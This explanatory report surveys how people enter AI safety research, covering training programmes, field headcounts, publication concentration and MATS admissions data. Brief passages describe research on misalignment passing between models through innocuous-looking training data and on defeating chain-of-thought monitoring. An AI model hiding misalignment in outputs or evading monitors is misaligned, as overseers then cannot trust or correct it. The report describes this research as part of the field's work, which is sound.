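# Barriers to entering AI safety research

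## How people come to work on AI safety research

AI safety research is technical and policy research meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The field is small and young, with most of its growth since 2021, and its main centres are the San Francisco Bay Area and London. No standard degree leads into it. People mostly enter through short courses, part-time projects and fellowships run by non-profits and AI companies, and far more people start these than end up in paid research work. Many of those who don't get that work say that there are too few openings or that they can't find them.

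### The work and who pays for it

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes technical work as ranging from empirical (experiments on existing AI models) to theoretical (mathematics and careful argument about systems that may not exist yet).

A project by fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is a good example of empirical work. The fellows had a language model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, then trained a second model on them. The second model came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection with birds. Strict filtering of the numbers did not prevent this, but the effect appeared only when both models had the same base model. The fellows found that misalignment (roughly, a model's tendency to act against what its makers intend) passes between models in the same way. AI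 companies often train new models on text from older ones, so they can't count on screening that text to catch the problem.

Some fellows at MATS, a large research fellowship in Berkeley and London, work on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. For instance, they test whether an overseer can rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and look for ways to defeat this monitoring. Abram Demski's group in the same programme uses mostly proofs and philosophical argument to study when people could justifiably trust an AI system. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek (2026) lists several kinds of policy work, including legal research, technical research that bears on policy, and writing internal rules at AI companies.

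The best-known employers are the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, all have safety teams. Non-profit institutes do much of the rest of the research. Redwood Research works on control, METR measures whether new models have dangerous abilities, and the Alignment Research Center does theory. At universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, professors lead the research, so newcomers often join as doctoral students. 80,000 Hours guesses that universities pay less than other employers. Governments have entered the field more recently, and Britain's AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced models. Some researchers have no employer and live on grants. The course provider BlueDot Impact, for example, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field.

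Where a person works matters partly because companies keep their best models closed to outsiders. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the researcher David Krueger says many people feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models. This may be an exaggeration, since some company employees report having hardly more access than academics.

### The usual route

Advisers and programme organisers describe much the same sequence: an introductory course, some skill-building, a first small project, a mentored fellowship, and then a job, a grant or a new organisation. This sequence reflects what people recommend more than data on the paths researchers have taken. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, a 2025 forum post, pointed out how little research there is on what a typical path looks like.

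BlueDot Impact is the main provider of introductory courses, and describes them as the main entry point into the field. Its *Technical AI Safety* course is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. Participants read and write for two or three hours at a time, then discuss the material on a video call with about eight others and a facilitator. People have to apply to join a group, and Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, wrote about how BlueDot could attract and accept strong participants, so there is some selection. The readings are open to anybody, and Landes (2026), in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)*, explains that outside groups can mostly use the curricula to run their own sessions without permission. BlueDot Impact also offers *The Future of AI*, a two-hour introduction that people take alone, with no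 prerequisites.

Skill-building mostly means learning to program and experiment with neural networks. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp of four to five weeks in London; its ninth round runs from 5 October to 6 November 2026 with about 30 participants. Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and have an interview. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but gives no stipend. The bootcamps that ML4Good (2026) announced for September and October last nine days and take about 20 people each, with a technical and a governance track. ML4Good looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and participants generally pay for their own travel. TARA is a 14-week part-time programme for people who can't leave a job or a degree; its organisers describe it in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are*.

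A first project can be small. Apart runs hackathons, open to anyone, in which teams attempt a piece of research, often over a weekend. AI Safety Camp puts people into online teams that work part-time for several months under a project leader. SPAR, also part-time, pairs newcomers with mentors, who choose whom they take. BlueDot's Project Sprint, which requires applicants to be able to code, offers 30 hours of work on one technical contribution, with weekly advice from someone in the field.

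The mentored fellowship is the step that most resembles a job. MATS opened its autumn 2026 cohort on 28 September. The program is full-time for ten weeks and provides $5,000 a month to live on, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Any adult may apply, and MATS does not require earlier experience in AI safety, but the application has several stages. Applicants first choose broad research areas, called tracks. Those who progress then apply to streams, each of which is a research agenda with one or more mentors who guide fellows through related projects. One applicant to an earlier round also needed two references and took a coding assessment and a work test (yeedrag, 2025, *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*). LASR Labs is a full-time fellowship in London whose participants work towards academic papers. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which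 produced the owl experiment, is a similar fellowship inside a frontier company.

After a fellowship, some people take jobs, get grants or found organisations. Others stay on, for example through the extensions of six to twelve months that MATS funds. Apollo Research, which now employs safety researchers, came out of MATS. Incubators such as Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab help founders, but Zurek observes that incubators and funders want credibility, which people generally earn by following the research route. People who want to found an organisation therefore generally still need to go through the earlier steps.

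Plenty of people skip steps. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers to apply for some research jobs straight away, and says it has seen exceptionally talented people move over from other quantitative fields in under a year. It cites a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which was interested in interviewing engineers who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. However, the guide says that the vast majority of research leads, who set a team's direction, have a doctorate.

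Anyone can read BlueDot's curriculum, work through ARENA's published exercises or enter an Apart hackathon. Almost all other programmes select their participants, and they are generally more selective the more of an experienced researcher's time they include. ARENA's materials, for example, are free to all, but it has room for only about 30 people in person. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, which its author updated in September 2026, places the programmes in a grid with four stages, from activities with "no gate" to competitive full-time fellowships such as MATS. The author filled in the grid with the help of an AI model and admits that the placements are debatable. One commenter thought it "wild" to see SPAR and AI Safety Camp in the same box as ERA, a full-time paid fellowship.

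### How the route arose

Until the late 2010s, there was almost no established route into AI safety research. A handful of institutes did the work, mainly the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. People joined the field by writing on the same internet forums as the researchers, attending workshops or knowing someone. AI Safety Camp began in 2018 and put outsiders in teams to work on a project. A reading course, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can), followed in 2021, and MATS took its first fellows around the start of 2022.

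BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* announced the course's early 2023 round, run by the same team under a new name. That version had eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project. BlueDot now lists the project as a separate course with its own application, so newcomers who want to do both must apply twice.

The field has grown quickly since then. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range from 1,100 to a few thousand for everyone working on those risks, technical or not. BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and MATS has moved to three cohorts a year. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone, roughly seven times the 2022 estimate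 of technical researchers.

### The complaint

Khvostov, in *On-ramps for mid-career non-Anglophone entrants to AI safety*, calls the pathway "open in theory and inaccessible in practice". Khvostov came to the field after fifteen years of editorial work in Russian-language media and found that the programmes suited young, academic applicants who were comfortable in English and could move and work unpaid for a while. The organisers of TARA describe skilled engineers and researchers who are "locked out" of full-time fellowships overseas. *Problems of people new to AI safety and my project ideas*, which draws on interviews, reports far more junior people than the field can absorb, and confusion among them about what to do next. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* describes the frustration of people who have taken every BlueDot course and then receive a rejection letter that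 recommends BlueDot.

Someone who calls the field closed may mean that few institutions do the work, that beginners have too few places to apply for, that the first steps are unclear, or that nothing connects an introductory course to real research. Any one of these could be true without the others.

Counting staff, papers and cities can show whether AI safety research is concentrated in a few institutions, but concentration alone doesn't keep people out. If three companies did all the research and hired a thousand beginners a year, the field would be very concentrated but quite easy to enter.

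Admission records can help show whether there is a shortage of places, but a low acceptance rate can have other causes. The same person may apply to six programmes, and a programme without formal requirements will attract people who aren't ready. Establishing a shortage also requires asking employers why they don't take more people. Zurek reports that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, but gives no figures. If that is right, part of the scarcity comes from how high organisers set their standards, or how well they can recognise who meets them.

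Evidence on whether newcomers find the steps unclear has to come from newcomers themselves, through interviews and personal accounts, though frustrated people probably write more of these accounts. The accounts conflict. Khvostov says that an outsider can't easily tell which signals matter to employers. *An Outsider's Roadmap into AI Safety Research (2025)* describes the path as steep but "more clearly marked than I expected". However, its author, a data scientist, was one month in and still doing courses and exercises, the stage where guidance is most plentiful.

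The "missing middle" is a possible gap between introductory courses and research fellowships. After 30 hours of reading, a course graduate knows the main ideas, but a fellowship mentor wants someone who can run an experiment and preferably has already run one. Finding out whether people get stuck between the two would mean following course graduates to see where they stop and whether a small project helps them continue. The readiness grid lists nine technical programmes at the "first research" stage, but several, including ARENA and LASR Labs, are full-time and selective. Course graduates who have jobs have few options besides SPAR and AI Safety Camp.

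What would help depends on which of these claims is true. A website that lists research ideas might help a person who doesn't know where to start, but if there are too few jobs, it would mostly add to the number of people competing for them.

Pivotal, another London fellowship, puts acceptance rates at programmes like its own between 1 and 5%. These rates show that the fellowships are hard to enter, but not that they should be easier to enter. Mentors are few, and helping a struggling fellow takes time from their own research. *AI safety undervalues founders* defends roughly the present arrangement, with wide outreach at the start and high standards at ARENA and MATS.

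Showing that the bar is too high would require knowing what the people below it could have done, and whether it would have been worth the mentor's time. The best people to study would be applicants who only just missed the cutoff. SPAR tells applicants that the difference between those it accepts and those it rejects can be small, though organisers might also say this to console people they reject. Zurek adds that even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. If so, some capable people are rejected through bad luck. Khvostov's objection would apply even if every applicant were assessed perfectly. Months of unpaid study and side projects favour people with savings or few obligations, and people who can't take that time may never apply.

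## How concentrated the field is, by headcounts and publications

AI safety research looks fairly concentrated when measured by staff at dedicated organisations but hardly concentrated at all when measured by papers, mostly because the two counts include different things.

### Who employs the researchers

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so counting them means going through organisations one by one. The most detailed published count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Its author checked each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and recent research, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). The result for September 2025 was 604 people in technical research at 67 active organisations, plus about 500 in policy, governance and advocacy.

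The largest technical employers on the list are Britain's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR with 31, and Google DeepMind and Apart with 30 each. Together, these five employ 181 of the 604 people on the list, or 30%. The ten largest employ 48%.

The Herfindahl index squares each employer's share of the total and adds up the squares across the whole list. A field with one employer would score 1, and a field of *n* equal-sized employers would score 1/*n*. The technical list scores about 0.032, the same as a field of 31 equal-sized employers. The actual sizes are very uneven, and 38 of the employers have five people or fewer.

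The company figures are the weakest part of this count. One commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and the author agreed that the company figures could be too low. Another noticed that the new version had raised its numbers for past years, and suggested that the true total might be 50 to 100% higher. The technical list also has only one Chinese group, at Peking University.

Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), gives a separate "rough estimate" for the companies. According to a second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. About 200 of these were at OpenAI, compared with 15 in the September count.

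The September count, which omits xAI, lists 85 people at the companies, or 14% of technical researchers. If Olson's figure of 373 is right, their share is 42%. Mentat notes that Olson didn't define "safety" roles, so her figure may include policy staff and content moderators. The companies' real share is probably between 14% and 42%.

A better count may be coming. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes a project for MATS that tried in spring 2026 to estimate the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation. The project also relied almost entirely on public information.

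The list of employers allows a rough estimate of where people work, which none of these counts records. Nine of the ten largest employers, all except Apart, have their main offices in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, and they employ 43% of the people on the technical list. Some of their staff work elsewhere, but Redwood Research and many other small organisations are also in these two places, so the true share of people working there is probably above half.

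AI jobs in general also cluster, though apparently less. Brookings' *New data shows that without intervention generative AI jobs will continue to cluster in the same big tech hubs* found that nearly a quarter of American generative AI job postings in the year to July 2023 were in the Bay Area. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* argues that putting too much of the field in one place leads to groupthink, and that hubs in other cities would help founders create jobs there. It adds that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities.

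### Who writes the papers

The *AI safety* page of Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. Authors at American institutions contributed to 21% of them, those at Chinese institutions to 12%, those at German ones to 5% and those at British ones to 4%. These shares are slightly too low because some articles lack information on where the authors work. In a smaller set of heavily cited articles, the American share is 30% and the Chinese share 16%.

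Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles, 646. The American figures imply a total of about 56,000, so its share is only about 1%. In an earlier edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, Google came first and Tsinghua University was the only institution outside the United States in the top ten. The newer top ten also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Technical University of Munich.

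The 1,100 people in the September headcount probably wrote only a small part of the 56,000 articles. The Observatory must be using a much broader idea of AI safety that includes a lot of work by people who would not describe themselves as members of the field.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* uses a narrower definition that separates AI safety from ethics, fairness and general reliability. A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three major machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 of them as AI safety. The annual count rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though NeurIPS 2026 had not yet taken place.

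A further search of the full texts for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders found that MATS led 48 papers, the Montreal institute Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42. Counting all co-authors raises Google DeepMind's total to 107 papers, which is still only about 5% of all papers.

| What is in the count | Total | Largest institution | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at safety organisations, 2025 (*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*) | 604 | UK AI Security Institute | 8% |
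| Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2026 (*How much of ML research is about AI safety*) | about 2,300 | Google DeepMind (among organisations on the authors' list) | 5% |
| English-language safety articles, 2019–2024 (Emerging Technology Observatory) | about 56,000 | Carnegie Mellon | 1% |

Only about 600 of the conference papers had a link to any organisation or funder on the list. In 2019, 5 of 9 papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Nine papers are too few to establish a trend, but the totals imply a share of roughly a third for 2019 to 2025 combined, so the share does seem to have fallen. The authors estimate that their search missed about 10% of affiliations, which would not change this result much. The dedicated organisations publish more every year, but everyone else's output has grown faster.

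Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics here means work on fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI. They then linked authors who had written a paper together and found that 83.1% of links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. After five steps through the network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

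They also describe the contact between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 52.9% with random labels, so most of the dependence on a few people comes from the general shape of the network. About half of the authors with two or more papers had also used vocabulary from both camps.

Roytburg and Miller's study shows that safety researchers rarely coauthor papers with ethics researchers. It can't show whether they coauthor with beginners, because Roytburg and Miller excluded everyone with only one paper, who made up 78% of all authors.

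### What outsiders can't use

Institutions shut people out when they keep their results private, when outsiders can't use their models and computers, when they hire only people who can come to the office, or when a few donors decide what gets funded. The evidence differs a lot between these barriers.

According to Transformer, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers and commented mostly on how the findings would look. Researchers came to avoid projects they might not be allowed to publish. An outsider therefore can't always tell whether a company has already answered a question, and may spend months repeating its work.

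It is difficult to measure how much research AI companies keep private. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke classified 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But the analysis missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and a commenter pointed out that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable. Without knowing how much of that work there is, outsiders can't tell what share of the companies' research is about safety.

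Contact with outsiders may also be getting harder. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reports that the three researchers think their dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns or working with independent experts. They are in a dispute with their former employer, so their view is weak evidence about what other staff will do. Still, none of these accounts suggests that companies have become more open since 2022.

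Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. No university department can afford that. Outsiders can usually pay to send questions to a company's model, but they can't examine its internal workings.

Access has loosened most for research on open-weight models, which anyone can download, inspect internally and retrain. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in the conference data, with 657 of the 2,328 papers. Outsiders can't do that kind of research on a closed model, so many of these papers presumably used open ones. Training programmes such as MATS also pay for computing. Neither open models nor this funding helps someone study how a particular closed model behaves or how its maker trained it.

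Structured access, in which companies would let approved researchers use their systems under agreed rules, is still mostly a proposal. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that new monitoring software makes it increasingly feasible, but that it would probably also require legal protection from liability.

By headcount, many of the jobs are in two expensive regions in two countries. These figures don't measure how many capable people are kept out by the need to move or get a visa. Online courses, AI Safety Camp's remote teams and TARA's part-time programme have made it easier to train without moving, but they help less if the employers someone wants to join afterwards are in Berkeley.

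Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. In the conference data, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder, and 8 for the Future of Life Institute.

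One donor is far ahead of the other safety philanthropists. But those 120 papers are only about 5% of all safety papers, and the two largest employers on the September list are a government institute and a company with its own revenue. A computer science doctoral student may never need a safety philanthropist's money. People who take the usual route probably will, because the same small group of donors pays for much of the training, including MATS and ARENA. A change in Coefficient's priorities would therefore affect newcomers more than the field's total output.

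### The insularity argument

Transformer criticises the AI safety community for training, funding and publishing within its own circle. Donors connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, pay for the training programmes. Graduates join organisations that the same donors support, and many of them publish on forums that the community runs. METR, for example, was founded by someone from a frontier company and has hired people from EA funding and recruiting organisations. Joining the Alignment Forum, a site for research posts, requires the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

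The article gives examples of problems this concentration may cause. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the academic literature. Critics of research on "scheming" (when AI systems secretly pursue their own aims) worry that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect AI to be dangerous will read too much into their results.

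In interviews with AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), "being too insular" was one of the most common answers about the movement's mistakes. The interviewer chose participants partly for diversity of opinion and warns that they may not represent the field.

Some researchers argue that normal academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center adds that people who expect AI to overtake humans within two years may not want to spend time writing papers. Peer review in computer science is also often poor because overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots.

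The conference data count against the criticism if it is about the whole subject. About five in six safety papers in 2026 had no detectable link to the community's organisations or funders, so people can publish AI safety research at the best venues without belonging to that community. But the definition of safety used here is broad. It includes 298 papers on adversarial robustness (making models resistant to inputs designed to fool them) and 457 on alignment training, which many people work on for ordinary engineering reasons.

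The criticism is better supported on the topics the community regards as most urgent. The study found 9 papers on AI control in eight years, and 34 on scheming and deception. The model assigned each paper to just one topic, so some control papers may be under "monitoring". Even so, most of this work must be appearing as preprints, reports and forum posts, which the study doesn't cover. Someone who wants to work on control therefore has to follow work that appears largely outside the usual academic venues.

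Speed explains only part of this. A group can post a preprint today and still submit the paper to a conference, as most machine-learning researchers do. The dedicated organisations do this too, and their papers at these conferences rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026. When the researcher David Krueger asked people outside academia why they didn't publish at such venues, they said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Of these reasons, only being busy has much to do with speed, and the first is close to what the critics mean by insularity.

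### Jobs and hiring

Organisations that started in 2022 or later employ about 60% of the people on the September 2025 list. The interpretability company Goodfire, which began in 2024, already had 29 people. These organisations must have hired nearly all their staff within about four years, so the field has hired quickly for its size. But a headcount doesn't show whether they hired beginners or took experienced people from each other and from the AI companies, as METR did for some of its staff.

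Headcounts are more useful for judging how many jobs there are. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the growth in technical staff at 21% a year, or about 130 additional jobs on a base of 604. Even twice that number would be small next to the 2,000 to 2,500 people Zurek expects to finish research fellowships in 2026. The comparison is rough because it leaves out policy jobs, replacements for people who leave, and universities that aren't on the list. Some fellows also have jobs or degrees to return to. But the gap is wide enough that spreading the same jobs over more employers and cities would still leave many fellows without one.

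## How many applicants get a fellowship, by admission records

Most of the evidence on fellowship admissions comes from MATS. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs it, says the programme accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025 the rate had fallen to 4.3% of all applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

Between summer 2022 and summer 2026, places at MATS roughly quadrupled, while applications rose more than twentyfold. In summer 2022 MATS had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and an acceptance rate of 33% implies roughly a hundred applicants. It had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in winter 2023–24. For summer 2026 it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and about 2,200 people applied. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026, according to Kidd, so a lack of willing mentors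 can't be the only limit on places.

### The summer 2026 round at MATS

The most detailed account of a single round is MATS (2026), an unsigned working analysis of the programme's data, made up of 31 short reports and dated 10 May. Its notes mention an instruction file for Claude, so an AI model probably did part of the work. The text sometimes contradicts the tables, which are more reliable because they come more directly from the data.

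MATS's public pages support part of this account. The 126 offers in the analysis fit the 120 fellows that MATS announced, and MATS describes much the same stages for its winter 2027 round. The number of applicants is harder to check, because Kidd's rates cover only earlier rounds. For summer 2025, though, *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications, and the analysis has mentor ratings for 106 of that cohort's fellows, which gives a rate of 7.3%, close to Kidd's 7%.

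For summer 2026, *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* has these numbers:

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got an interview, a work test or a ranking | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Got a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
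| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Applicants first filled in a form about their background, experience and motivation, and chose one or more tracks. A language model then removed 212 people who clearly fell below a minimum standard.

At the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS used the score to decide who went forward. This was the largest cut, removing 1,187 people. Together, the first two stages eliminated nearly two-thirds of applicants before any mentor considered them. This screening was new in 2026. In earlier rounds each stream reviewed its own applicants, although the previous round had added some central review.

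According to the text of the analysis, about 600 applicants advanced on their scores, not 804. MATS also added at least 118 applicants with lower scores, which probably explains most of the difference.

Those who got through applied to particular streams. Mentors read these applications, held interviews or set work tests, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS makes the final match using both mentors' and applicants' rankings. Of the 189 applicants whom mentors ranked, 63 went on the waiting list.

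The empirical track had 1,683 applicants and made 107 offers, a rate of 6.4%. The rates for theory and technical governance were slightly lower, at 5.2% and 5.4%. Policy and strategy was at 3.8%, and compute infrastructure was at 2.2%, with only 6 offers. These groups overlap because many people applied to several tracks. The differences are fairly small, and no track appears easy to get into.

### How the score works

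For the empirical track, the score combines three grades:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The final score runs from 0 to 4.

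A hypothetical applicant with adjacent experience is a software engineer who has finished an introductory course and one small research project. Assuming each grade also runs from 0 to 4, she might get 2 for research skills, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 4 for software engineering, 2 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

Her technical grade is 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.20 × 2 = 2.6. Her score is 0.50 × 2 × 0.85 + 0.35 × 2.6 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.21.

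The average first-time applicant scored 1.51, so she is well ahead of most newcomers. But first-time applicants who reached mentor review on the empirical track averaged 2.44. Her score probably puts her in the second-highest fifth of the track. According to *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, 58% of that fifth reached mentor review and 8.4% got a ranking. Of the 147 people with a ranking on this track, 107 received an offer. If the same proportion holds for ranked applicants in her fifth, her chance of an offer is about 6%.

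Her software engineering skills add little to her score, which would fall by just 0.21 if she had a 2 for them instead of the maximum. One more point for research skills would raise it by 0.43. The formula gives most weight to research experience, which people usually lack when they apply for their first research position. This makes sense for a mentor who wants results and has only ten or twelve weeks with a fellow, but it makes MATS less suitable as a first step into research than its lack of formal requirements suggests.

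A very high score doesn't make admission likely either. In the top fifth nearly everybody reached mentor review, but only 28.7% got a ranking. (The text claims 60 to 70% for the top tenth, which is impossible if the top fifth averages 28.7%.)

### Whom the mentors chose

Across the empirical track as a whole, when one applicant whom mentors ranked is compared with one whom they didn't, both picked at random, the ranked applicant has the higher MATS score 82% of the time. With a useless score, this would happen half the time. The 82% is partly circular, because most people with low scores never reached a mentor and so couldn't be ranked. Among those who did reach one, the figure was 68%, so mentors agreed with the score moderately often.

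*B6 — How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* recommends setting a hard minimum score that would exclude the lowest 30 to 40% of applicants at mentor review, because mentors essentially never rank people in the lowest tenths. But its own table shows that mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the next and 30% of the third. These three tenths contain 32 of the 130 ranked applicants in the table, so excluding the lowest 30% would have removed about a quarter of the applicants mentors ranked.

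Some of those 32 had probably reached mentor review by another route, so their success may not show how ordinary applicants with low scores would do. *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* has a more direct comparison. Mentors ranked 5 of the 14 people MATS let through because of strong coding-test results, but none of the 14 ordinary applicants who had only just made the cutoff. One mentor also runs a separate selection process with its own training. Among its trainees, 14 had failed MATS's second stage, and 8 of them got a ranking, mostly from that mentor. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the central score misses some people whom mentors value once they have other information.

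Streams that study the inside of models gave a lot of weight to mathematics and research skills, whereas those working on control and oversight cared more about software engineering and soft skills. A single score can't suit all of them, so the invented engineer might do much better with a stream working on control than her total score would indicate.

In *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation got a ranking, compared with 7.2% of other applicants. The difference was smaller for referees from academic machine learning (11.3% with one, 7.1% without). Applicants with a referee from industry outside AI were less likely to get a ranking than those without one (4.4% compared with 9.2%).

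The nearly threefold difference in chances may not be due to the reference itself, because people with such a referee have usually already worked or studied with an AI safety group and may be better prepared. Among empirical applicants who reached mentor review, having an AI safety referee was by itself only a weak predictor of being ranked. Still, MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers are significant signals of fit, so such references probably have some effect of their own. Newcomers from outside the field are at a disadvantage here, but 140 of the 189 people whom mentors ranked had no referee at an AI safety organisation.

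Returning applicants also did better than first-timers. About a quarter of the people who applied in summer 2026 had applied before, and they made up nearly half of those whom mentors ranked. According to *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants' higher scores explain part of the gap. But at mentor review on the empirical track, where the two groups had almost the same average score (2.51 and 2.44), mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers.

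Several explanations are possible. People may have become better researchers since their first attempt, or they may have learned how to fill in the form. Those who came close the first time may also be more likely to try again. Only the first explanation would mean that another year of preparation helps. The form recorded whether people had applied before, but not when or how far they had got, so the data can't show which explanation is right. MATS does say that it routinely accepts people after numerous attempts.

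*A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests whether other information improves on the score. The number of AI safety activities an applicant had done added nothing, and how long they had spent on the subject added almost nothing. A test of research taste (the ability to choose promising questions and drop bad ones) added the most, but this improvement could be due to chance. The activities may still help indirectly if they improve someone's research skills, but another course or discussion group probably won't impress a mentor by itself.

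### Whether admission predicts performance

Mentors' choices show whom they expected to do well. MATS can check whether they were right by comparing applications with the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme. Fellows from summer 2026 had no ratings yet when the analysis came out, so this evidence comes from the previous three cohorts.

All three cohorts took the same commercial coding test, from CodeSignal. *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that the test predicted admission fairly well. A successful applicant outscored an unsuccessful one 70 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. But the test did not predict how mentors later rated fellows, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

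The data suggest that, among fellows, a higher coding score does little to predict who will do better research. Only people who were admitted have ratings, and each cohort had between 57 and 71 fellows with both a rating and a test result. Fellows admitted despite a poor coding result presumably had other strengths, which those with excellent results may have lacked. The test could therefore be useful for sorting all applicants and still show no relation to performance among fellows.

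The analysis recommends that MATS drop the test or give it less weight. For the winter 2027 round, MATS still lists a three-to-five-hour coding assessment for empirical applicants who reach that stage. This may be a different test, because MATS had already switched to a custom version for summer 2026.

Other parts of the application did only slightly better. *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test results, education and, in the later two cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and publications. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts. The paper's text gives less than 25%, which doesn't match the last two figures. Each calculation used only 55 to 67 fellows and around seven predictors, so chance alone would explain about a tenth of the variation. The usual correction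 lowers the highest figure to about a quarter. So at least three-quarters of the variation in mentors' ratings came from things that these parts of the application did not capture.

Some of that remainder may have nothing to do with the fellow's ability, since a project can fail or a fellow and a mentor may work badly together. The ratings are also crude. Mentors score domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission separately, but one overall impression accounts for 60 to 70% of the variation in all four.

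The new score from 2026 hasn't been properly tested yet. The only early evidence comes from a take-home task that Anthropic designed for one group of mentors. Among the 87 people who took it, the score barely correlated with their results (0.05). They had all passed the earlier selection, so the same caution applies as with the coding test.

Kidd says that fellows' technical ability has risen consistently, and cites mentors' ratings, coding scores and later jobs. Some people in the field believe that the typical fellow has become weaker, particularly in understanding why AI might be dangerous. They argue that tougher competition rewards people who are good at looking like strong candidates. The analysis doesn't settle this, but it contradicts Kidd on mentors' ratings, which stayed at an average of about 7 out of 10 over the four cohorts before summer 2026. Mentors may have come to expect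 more, in which case fellows could have improved without their ratings rising.

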